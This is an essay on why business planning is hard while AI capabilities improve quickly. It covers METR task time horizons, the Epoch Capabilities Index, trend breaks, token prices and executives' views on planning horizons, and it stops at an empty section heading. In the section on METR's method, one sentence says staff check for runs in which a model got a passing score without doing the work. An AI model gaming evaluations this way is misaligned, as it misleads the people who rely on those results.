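# Planning and forecasting while AI improves quickly: why medium-term plans are hard and how predictable the trend is

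## What a company has to forecast when AI keeps improving

When a company hires someone, starts a product or signs a lease, it commits money based on the conditions it expects later. Business planning therefore depends on forecasts, many of them unwritten. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made some of these forecasts less reliable, because a model released next spring may do the work a company is hiring for today.

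In Axios' *The age of post-processable velocity*, Jim VandeHei, the news company's chief executive, said he could see ahead with confidence for six weeks at most. Yet researchers who measure AI models plot their progress as a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart, and such a line is easy to extend. Both can be right, because the researchers' line tracks the general ability of the best models, and a company has to forecast much more than that.

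### Planning horizons and lead time

A planning horizon is how far ahead a plan reaches. Here, short term means up to about three months, medium term means about six months to three years, and long term means anything beyond that. Lead time is the delay between committing to something and being able to use it.

A hypothetical start-up with 20 employees sells software for checking suppliers' invoices. This month it must choose what to build, and it is leaning towards a feature that reads handwritten delivery notes. Two engineers can finish that in three weeks, so the founders mostly need to know what today's models can do. They are also deciding whom to hire for next year. Finding a support specialist takes four months, and learning the product takes the new hire three more. If the specialist then has to earn back their salary over two years, the founders' forecast has to cover months 7 to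 31. The founders also need some idea of what their market will look like in five years, when companies may still buy invoice-checking software or may leave the whole job to a general AI agent.

As the hire shows, a company has to forecast at least to the end of the lead time, and usually well past it, because a commitment brings no benefit before then. Hiring a contractor who can start on Monday instead would shorten the forecast by seven months, even though AI would be no more predictable.

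### Exponential growth and logarithmic scales

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Much of the talk of AI progress following a straight line is based on the task time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes these figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a list it keeps updating. Another common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks.

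A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same percentage in every equal period. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, then stays constant too. If the quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every d months, its value after t months is

y = y₀ × 2^(t/d).

On an ordinary chart this curve stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d. Growth of 3% a year and growth of 300% a year both appear as straight lines, differing only in steepness. METR found that an exponential fitted its data for models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

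Forecasts that extend the same trend can differ by a factor of about two after one year, depending on the doubling time used. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) described a forecast she had made that January, when the best model had a task time horizon of about five hours. The time horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked faster, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months, which would raise the same five hours to 40 in a year.

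Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point at which the top models' scores are close to the highest level observed and no longer reliably distinguish the models. Of the 60 benchmarks it examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. METR reported a related limit in May 2026, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added much longer tasks. The newer results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as harder to measure. Each time the tasks change in this way, anyone extending the trend has to assume that the old and new measurements are comparable.

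### The separate forecasts

For the start-up, "how good will AI be?" breaks up into at least six questions:

1. what frontier models can do in general;
2. whether they can do its particular task, here reading a smudged delivery note and matching it to an invoice;
3. when a model good enough for that task arrives;
4. what it costs to run;
5. who else will offer the same thing, the model developers included;
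6. what customers will then pay.

Some of these may be easier to predict than others. General capability has the best records, but it is hard to get from those to a forecast for a particular task. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR expects task time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within METR's test suite, results vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a task time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing the model's average and the length of a job was therefore not enough to tell whether it could do the job.

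Work inside companies is messier still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task time horizons inferred from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam thinks this refutes the forecasts. The gap may be better read as a measure of how much shorter time horizons are on messy tasks than on tidy ones, but the practical result is much the same for a company whose tasks are messy.

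Error in the measured task time horizons also makes the arrival date uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more allowance for error in the human working times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings. If the doubling time is four months, a forecaster who knew it exactly could still be almost five months early or late. That hardly matters for a five-year view of the market, but it is most of the support specialist's lead time.

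Running costs have an obvious direction and a very unclear rate. Developers bill for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen, and got anything from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A job that costs $900 today would cost $100 next year at the slow end of that range and $1 at the fast end. (The steepest falls were also the most recent, so they may not last.)

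Opinion on AI prices can change within months. In April 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) described AI companies as looking to raise prices because computing capacity was short. By September, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cited data from the payments company Ramp showing that the effective price firms paid for tokens had fallen 41% since March. The shortage may still have been real. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices and rental prices for the chips that run the models had moved in opposite directions over the year, so a buyer who used one to forecast the other would have predicted the wrong direction.

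Competition explains part of the fall in prices. OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 26 June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens, and cut the price to $0.20 on 30 July. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) notes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to a Chinese rival, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task. A start-up that used Luna and set its own prices in early July would have based them on an input-token price five times what it was by the end of the month.

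The start-up can more easily forecast who will supply the models, at least in outline. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each held the top ECI score at some time between September 2024 and June 2026. In July 2026, new models from OpenAI and Anthropic came within 1.5 points of the record. The frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, so that gap represents less than six weeks of progress, and it is smaller than the margins of error. The start-up can therefore reasonably expect to have several suppliers with models of nearly equal strength. It cannot infer from this which rival will build a delivery-note reader, or whether a model developer will include one for free.

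The price customers will pay depends on everything else the company has to forecast. Suppose the feature costs $2 a month per customer to run and sells for $20. Cheaper tokens lower the company's costs, but they also lower its competitors' costs, and one of them could charge $5. VandeHei lists known competitors, understandable technologies, predictable customer behaviour and gradual improvement among the facts strategic planning relies on. Charts of AI progress are relevant only to the last of these.

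### Fast, steady and predictable

People often confuse three properties of AI progress. Progress is fast if the average growth rate is high. It is steady if that rate varies little from one period to the next. It is predictable if forecasts are close enough to the outcome to be useful for the decision at hand.

The invented figures below illustrate the difference between how fast a quantity grows and how predictable it is. Quantity A roughly doubles every year, while B grows by about 3% a year on average but swings widely. The forecaster knows each average rate at the start and extends it.

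| Year | A: forecast | A: outcome | B: forecast | B: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 198 | 103 | 130 |
| 2 | 400 | 405 | 106 | 92 |
| 3 | 800 | 796 | 109 | 125 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,610 | 113 | 113 |

The forecasts for A are never off by more than 1.3%, even though A grows sixteenfold. B ends almost where it started, but its forecasts are off by 26% in the first year and by 13 or 14% in each of the next two.

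Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated the average yearly change in cost for each of 66 technologies and how much individual years varied around that average. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year on average, and still fell by about 23% in a year one standard deviation worse than average. Primary aluminium costs fell by 2% a year on average, but rose by about 6% in an equally bad year. DNA sequencing costs fell faster than either, at about 57% a year, but varied so much that they fell by almost nothing in a bad year and by around 80% in a good one. Among the technologies that were clearly improving, those that improved faster also tended to vary more from year to year. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance.

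These figures also show that how predictable a cost is depends on how precise the forecast has to be. The direction of transistor costs was easier to predict than the direction of aluminium costs. But next year's aluminium cost was easier to predict to within 10%, because it hardly moved. A founder who only needs to know that models will get cheaper can rely on the direction of the trend, as a transistor buyer could. One who has to sign a fixed-price contract needs a more precise forecast.

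Steadiness is also different from predictability. A toy shop whose sales triple every December has very unsteady sales but can forecast them well. A steady series can still be hard to forecast because its slope may change, which is called a trend break. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that ability gained 6 a year. Over two years, a forecaster using the older rate would predict a gain of 12 points, while the newer rate would produce 28. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures and none in the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting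 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extending a trend assumes continuity, so the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

One can test whether a series is predictable with a backtest, which applies a forecasting method to only the data up to some past date and compares the forecast with what followed. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies at every date their records allowed, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases, is a cruder guide. Of the 66 technologies Farmer and Lafond began with, 53 had become cheaper at a statistically significant rate, so a forecaster who knew nothing else about a technology might start from a chance of about 80% that its costs fall. That estimate is reliable only if the 66 resemble the technology in question, and they were chosen mainly by whether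 data were available.

The records for AI are thinner. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) reports that revised benchmarks did not always keep the same scale, and that many of the repeated observations depend on a few sources. Several charts that agree may therefore be weaker evidence than they look. The invoice start-up has even less data for its own questions. It may have only four or five quarters of sales from which to forecast what customers will pay for a delivery-note reader, which is too little to backtest anything.

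## What founders, executives and investors say about planning

A start-up with too little data to test its forecasts has to rely on its founders' judgement. Several founders, executives and investors have said publicly how far ahead they trust their own judgement. Their answers range from five weeks to ten years, partly because they were forecasting different things.

### How far ahead they plan

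VandeHei arrived at his six-week figure while preparing for a board meeting. In his August 2026 article for Axios, he recalls reacting to a discussion of the next six months with "This is pure fantasy". The company was having an excellent year, but he told the board that this could change within a month. That November, his *We're all chaos CEOs in the AI age* (2026) still described a sustained period of constant change triggered by AI.

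Dan Cox, the chief technology officer of Axios, wrote in *Axios CTO is living your coming AI reality* in February 2026 that the company no longer signed software contracts longer than a year, and that he would insist on six months if he could. He expected Axios to be able to build such software itself before long, at almost no cost.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave a similar account from inside a company that makes the models. He spoke on the Lenny's Podcast episode *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*, released on 10 April 2025. OpenAI wrote a roadmap every quarter and a strategy for the year. In Metacast's transcript, Weil says he did not "for a second believe" that these documents described what the company would release three months later, let alone six or nine. His teams would throw out a roadmap halfway through because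 they had learned new things. He still found planning useful because it made people review what had worked and check what they needed from other teams.

The shortest figure, five weeks, comes from a conversation that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) released as *Ben Horowitz on AI Infrastructure, Economics and The New Laws of Software*. In Versolexis's transcript, Alex Rampell, who is interviewing his colleague Ben Horowitz, the firm's cofounder, says a good product might once have had ten years to run, or five, and "now it might be like five weeks". Horowitz says soon afterwards that some of these changes tend to take much longer than people think. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A16z’s Ben Horowitz sees ‘AI anxiety’ consuming Silicon Valley founders*, attributes the five-week figure to Horowitz instead of Rampell.

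Rampell was guessing how long a product stays ahead of its rivals, and he could be right even if the future is no harder to predict. If every product reliably stayed ahead for five weeks, a company could schedule the replacements years in advance. The "AI anxiety" in Lichtenberg's headline is a different complaint. Founders fear moving too slowly, and they could fear that even if they knew exactly what was coming.

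Justin Bartak, the founder of a small software company called Orbyt Labs, reports in *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change* (2026) that for a full quarter, less than three weeks passed between one forced decision and the next. He lost a day when a government banned the model he was using, but he lost a month to a version upgrade he made himself.

Jordan Fisher, who had been through the start-up programme Y Combinator as a founder, advised founders to plan about two years ahead instead of the customary six months. He gave this advice in his Y Combinator talk, *Ask These Questions Before Starting An AI Startup* (2025), even though he opened it by saying he was probably more confused than he had ever been. According to Summify's machine-written summary, he had previously counted predicting technology trends among his strengths. He recommended the longer horizon because he thought artificial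 general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, was extremely likely within a few years. He wanted founders to consider how AGI would affect their hiring, product and sales before committing to any of them, rather than to write a two-year roadmap.

### Why they distrust longer plans

The speakers' reasons fall into five groups, and only two of these are mainly about what AI can do.

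| Reason | Mainly a question of |
|---|---|
| The technology under the product changes | Capability |
| A model supplier may become a competitor | Competition |
| Rivals can copy a product more cheaply | Competition |
| Customers change what they buy and what they will pay | Demand |
| The company needs different staff | Capability |

Weil compared AI models with databases. He guessed that a company's database might be 5% better than the one it used two years ago, so product teams can treat it as fixed and think about their customers. With AI, he said, computers could do something new every two months. He added that a product for a model that gets a task right 60% of the time has to be very different from one for a model that gets it right 95% or 99.5% of the time. If a model read 60% of delivery notes correctly, the invoice start-up would need a person to check every note and a screen to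 check them on. At 99.5%, it might check only the notes with large sums. One model release could therefore make a plan to build that screen and hire checkers worthless.

A new model can also rescue a failing product. Weil's interviewer recalled that StackBlitz had spent seven years on a product that was failing, and that it worked once Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone writing a sensible six-month plan just before that release might have recommended shutting the product down.

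Founders also worry that the company supplying their model will start selling the same product. When the interviewer asked Weil about this, he said that OpenAI would never have the people or the know-how to build most of the possible products, and that much of the necessary data was inside other companies. He may well be right, but his answer also suited OpenAI, which had three million developers using its models at the time and wanted more.

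Horowitz made a more specific argument about Navan, a business travel company whose board he sits on. Navan needs relationships with airlines and hotels around the world and connections to its customers' budgeting systems. It also has to sell to corporate travel managers, which in his view neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to do. He was less sure that booking travel with AI would remain technically difficult. By the same reasoning, a model developer could probably add handwriting recognition to a general product easily, but might not bother to replicate the start-up's links to hundreds of suppliers' accounting systems.

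Horowitz thinks two things that used to protect software companies from competitors no longer do. A company two years behind a competitor used to be unable to catch up by hiring a thousand engineers, but he says enough money for chips and some good data can now solve almost any software problem. Customers also used to stay because moving their data and learning a new interface were painful. Horowitz says "that moat is gone" because AI has made the data easy to move and the choice of interface matters little to an AI agent.

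Cox's account suggests how quickly the time needed to build software can fall. One of his best engineers spent three weeks on a project in early 2025. A year later, using teams of AI agents, the engineer finished a similar one in 37 minutes, which is nearly 200 times faster, counting 40 hours to the week. This is a single striking example, and Axios's competitors can buy the same agents. More people may also be trying the same ideas, which better models make possible. An attendee from the law firm Fredrikson found that about one in four people they spoke to at a 2026 Y Combinator event was working on some version of a secure sandbox for AI, a closed environment where agents can run safely.

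Demand is harder to predict because buyers have AI too. Fisher said large companies with capable agents could make purchasing decisions faster, which would help start-ups, or could write their own software and buy less of it. He also thought AI might raise customers' standards, in which case exceptional applications would still sell. Shorter contracts also make demand harder to predict. Cox's refusal to sign for more than a year gives Axios more freedom, but a supplier that used to count on a three-year contract now has to forecast a renewal every year.

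Staffing plans depend on which tasks people will still do. VandeHei warns that a company can plan its staff around tasks that software can do weeks later. Lenny's Newsletter, in its notes on the Weil interview, reports that OpenAI supported more than 400 million users with 30 to 40 customer support staff. The invoice start-up is about to hire a support specialist, so it would want to know how OpenAI did this. One response is to hire people for their adaptability. In Sequoia Capital's *Notion’s Ivan Zhao*, the founder of the software company Notion says he wants "a jazz band, not a marching band", and has been hiring more people suited to that way of working.

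The main uncertainty in staffing is AI capability, but demand matters too. If AI makes each employee more productive, a company may sell more and still need as many people as before. VandeHei says Axios is using AI to cut back-office costs in local news so that it can hire more journalists.

### What they still forecast with confidence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that the underlying technology had improved exponentially over the previous three years, roughly as he had expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". In the interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models had advanced from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and were beginning to do doctoral and professional work. Models had gone further in code than in other areas,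 and he doubted that he would have predicted that specific direction.

Both of those qualifications matter more to someone running a company than to someone following the technology. If a model that can do the support specialist's job arrives in month 19 instead of month 31, the invoice start-up loses half of the two years in which the specialist was to earn back their salary. Amodei counts a one-year error as roughly on schedule, but it would be enough to make the hire a mistake. For a software company, the early progress in coding was probably the most important thing to foresee.

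Amodei was also much less sure about demand than about the technology. He had a hunch that the AI he expects, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", would exist within one or two years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one year later, or two, or conceivably five. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but large companies adopt new tools many months after start-ups do because the tools must first pass legal, security and compliance checks.

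Amodei said Anthropic's revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Despite roughly tenfold growth in both 2024 and 2025, he was still unsure about future demand. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026, and he called predicting demand a "hellish" problem when a company has to buy its compute a year ahead.

Axios, too, has acted on a forecast longer than VandeHei's six weeks. In a note to Cox's article, he says the company began preparing for AI's effects almost two years earlier, when its product and technology team had 90 people. By February 2026 the team had 43, and its output had more than doubled. To start preparing in 2024, Axios had to expect that fewer engineers would be able to do more work, but it didn't have to know which tools they would use or in which month the tools would be good enough. This is the company's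 own favourable account, given afterwards, and a company that cut staff on the same forecast and regretted it would be less likely to publish an article about it.

Some executives make confident predictions over even longer periods. Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, expects AGI within 18 months and a century of progress within a decade, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’*. In a separate interview, also transcribed by Versolexis, Horowitz mentions cancer and road deaths among the problems AI can now address, and expects fairly major effects to begin over the next 12 to 24 months. Anthropic (2026), introducing a panel of three founders of AI companies, says every such founder is betting both on a product and on where the models will be in six months.

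Weil's advice to developers also assumed the trend would continue. He told them to keep going if their product only just worked, because a better model would come along in a couple of months. He did not believe his own three-month roadmap for OpenAI's products, but he was willing to forecast how the models would improve over about the same period.

### Whether the medium term is the hardest

None of these speakers says that plans for the next one to three years are harder to make than both shorter and longer ones. VandeHei becomes less confident the further ahead he plans. He trusts the next six weeks, but thinks planning over months or years "seems hard, if not silly". Weil likewise trusted a six- or nine-month plan even less than a three-month one.

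Horowitz seems to find the distant future harder to predict than the medium term. Asked about venture capital in five or ten years, he said it was "particularly hard" to predict and described several possibilities. A few giant companies might end up owning everything, much as some 300 American car makers became three. Or AI might stop getting smarter, and the big developers would become something like electricity utilities that everyone else builds on. He could not tell whether a shortage of electricity would strengthen the largest companies or push people towards small models on their phones. He was more confident in his 12-to-24-month forecast, but it was about AI's effects on society in general, whereas a start-up has to predict its own market.

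Amodei comes closest to saying that the medium term is the hardest to predict. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%, but had only a hunch that it would arrive within one or two. However, any forecast that something will happen by a certain date becomes safer as the date moves later, so his 90% does not mean that he can describe the economy of 2036 better than that of 2028.

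His answers show why medium-term planning can be awkward for a business. He is fairly sure what will happen but unsure when, and a company making a two-year commitment has to guess the timing. VandeHei also sounds surer of the direction than of the timing, writing that the use of AI spreads "unevenly, messily, but undoubtedly". Neither man's remarks amount to a claim that the medium term is the hardest to forecast, and that claim would need evidence from elsewhere.

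### How far to trust the testimony

Most of these people have something to sell, and urgency often helps sell it. VandeHei's August article advises readers to simplify, then ends by promoting a newsletter for chief executives and a book called *Simplify*. Bartak's company offers AI consulting. Horowitz's firm had just raised $15 billion for four of its funds, and Weil and Amodei were speaking for companies that sell AI models. Dunham (2026), in *What AI 'doom trolling' means for workforce planning*, points out that the companies predicting workforce upheaval also sell the tools.

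This does not make them wrong. Some of their remarks did little to help their sales, and those probably deserve a little more trust than the promotional ones. For example, Horowitz told an audience that disruption often takes longer than expected, and Amodei admitted that he could not tell when the largest revenues would arrive.

A more basic weakness is that the speakers mostly report how the future feels to them. None of them lists their six-month predictions from earlier years and from 2026, with how often each set was right. Without such a record, it is hard to know whether VandeHei's forecasts have become worse or he has become more aware of their faults. He says the period he can predict with confidence has never before been as short as six weeks. But he was already running Axios in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic upset many six-month plans, so his claim is best read as a description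 of his mood in August 2026.

The speakers are also unusual in that they come mainly from software, media and investment, where AI has changed the work early. When Lichtenberg wrote about Horowitz in April 2026, fewer than 19% of US establishments had adopted AI, according to the Goldman Sachs economists he cites. A plumbing firm that year may have been planning its next two years much as it always had. Even within technology, the sample is skewed because people tend to hear from founders who succeeded. The attendee from Fredrikson made this survivor bias their main criticism of the Y Combinator event.

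A survey could reach a wider group, but the ones Lichtenberg cites don't measure how far ahead executives can forecast. KPMG found that roughly half of American workers named losing their job to AI as one of their main fears. WalkMe, a software company, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries and found that more than 54% of the workers had bypassed their company's AI tools at least once in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. A useful survey would collect forecasts from the same executives every quarter, covering their sales, prices and headcount at three months, one year and three years, and compare them with what happened.

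Amodei's claim that the technology stayed close to its expected path is also a recollection, and it flatters him. But it is easier to check than VandeHei's six-week figure, because the models have release dates and benchmark scores.

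## How steady measured AI progress has been

Two public records, METR's task time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), can be used to check Amodei's claim that the technology kept roughly to its expected path. In both, capability has grown at a fairly constant rate for a year or more at a time, but that rate about doubled around 2024.

### How METR measures the task time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the January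 2026 version, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

These people start each task without knowing the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the code might finish a two-hour task in much less time.

METR then gives each AI model a set of software tools, runs it six times on each of the same tasks and scores the results automatically. Staff also look for runs in which the model got a passing score without doing the work.

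Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. This is an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1. If t is the human time for a task in minutes and p is the model's chance of success, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and a larger β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

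t = 2^(α/β).

A hypothetical model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a time horizon of 2^7, or 128 minutes. Its chance of success is 86% on a 15-minute task and 24% on an eight-hour one. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 26 minutes or less, so a company that needs 80% reliability should expect a time horizon about a fifth as long.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate each model's time horizon. METR plots the horizons against release dates only afterward, so if the points fall on a straight line, that isn't a result of how the horizons were calculated.

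### How the doubling time has changed

In its first paper on the measure, in March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, removed or repaired some faulty ones, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new set and compared the doubling times. The table gives these in days, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR reported them.

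| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top row barely changed, partly because METR reused its old figures for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The three doubling times on the revised tasks correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. Newsroom America attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original chart, which is close to the middle row of the revision, but METR's own figure for that chart was seven months.

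The doubling times in this table differ for two reasons. Within each column, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, which suggests that progress sped up. Between the columns, the models are mostly the same and only the tests differ. The revision made the trend line steeper because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from the 2 hours and 17 minutes or so mentioned earlier, which was measured on the original tasks, to 3 hours and 34 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so that the revised figures measure a slightly different quantity.

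*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence up to August 2026, measured this stretching across seven models with results on both versions. A gap of one doubling on the original tasks became a gap of about 1.2 doublings on the revised ones, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The new tasks can therefore explain a good part of the difference between 165 and 131 days, but not the fall from 196 days to 109, which was measured on the original tasks. METR gave no interval for models released since 2024, so the size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence.

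METR changed the tasks again in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR added longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. A smaller revision in January had changed the measured growth rate, so this one may have too.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

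The ECI does not depend on human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) designed its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, to deal with saturation. An early model scores close to zero on a hard new benchmark, and a recent model gets nearly everything right on an old one, so a single benchmark seldom measures both well. Often the two models have not taken the same test.

The method estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, the expected score is

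score = σ(a × (C − D)).

Here σ is again the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Overlapping results allow the models and benchmarks to be placed on a single scale. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, A and C can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common.

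Only differences between C and D matter in the formula, so the units are arbitrary. In the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores exactly 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

Measured this way, the record since reasoning models appeared is strikingly regular. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models set a new high between September 2024 and June 2026, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 and ending with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. A straight line fitted to the 13 scores rises by 14 points a year and misses none of them by more than about 2.2 points, which is eight weeks of progress. That is no more than the uncertainty in the scores themselves. Claude Fable 5, for example, has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The pace was also almost identical in the two halves of the period: 14.8 points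 a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. (Both are slightly above 14 because they use only the end points.)

Models without reasoning gained only about 6 points a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

A chart of record-setting models can make the industry's progress look smoother than it is, because the chart can only go up and leaves out releases that fell short. In its April 2026 report on whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI checked for this by preparing its data in four ways, one of which included all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

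The index also reduces each model to one number, which Ho and colleagues admit is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Two models with equal ECI scores could therefore perform quite differently for a business that needs a model to read photographs of delivery notes.

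Still, the index agrees well with METR's measure of time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that a model's estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, so steady growth in ECI points goes with exponential growth in time horizons. The rate of capability growth they measured in 2025, before Epoch AI separated reasoning models from the rest, corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon every four or five months.

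### The trend break of 2024

Epoch AI's April report compared eight possible shapes for the trend on four measures, judging each shape by how well it predicted later results. The shapes ranged from a single straight line to curves that rise to infinity. A pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI did not commit to a precise growth rate.

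The cause is also less clear than the label "reasoning" suggests. Over the same few months, developers began letting models use more compute while answering and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. Because of this overlap, the trend lines alone can't show how much each change contributed.

A single straight line best fitted the remaining measure, an index built from the unusual machine-learning problems in a benchmark called WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at problems that allow so few attempts and no outside tools. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so even a real break in the trend would be hard to detect.

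The measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on these subjects, and a computer can check the answers by running a program against tests or comparing a number with the correct one. The result can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. No similar check exists for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to check.

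In one test in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers judged the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results show that models currently lag behind people on judgement, but measuring how fast the gap is changing would require running the same tests on several generations of models.

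Evidence on growth outside METR's main subjects is mixed. METR reports that its earlier work on other fields found similar exponential trends, although the time horizons were very different. Naam argues that real work is falling further behind the extrapolated trend. He reconstructs a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September 2026, and compares it with OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for its own internal work, which is 133 times shorter. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend did, but four months of data from one company is a weak basis for a growth rate.

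The invoice start-up's product involves both kinds of task. The measured trend is a better guide to how software will improve at copying numbers from delivery notes than at advising customers whether to challenge a supplier over a small discrepancy. Whether a number was copied correctly has a definite answer, and the company could build a large test from old notes. The right advice depends on the relationship between the customer and the supplier, and nobody may ever find out if the advice given was right.

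### How well the measurements hold up

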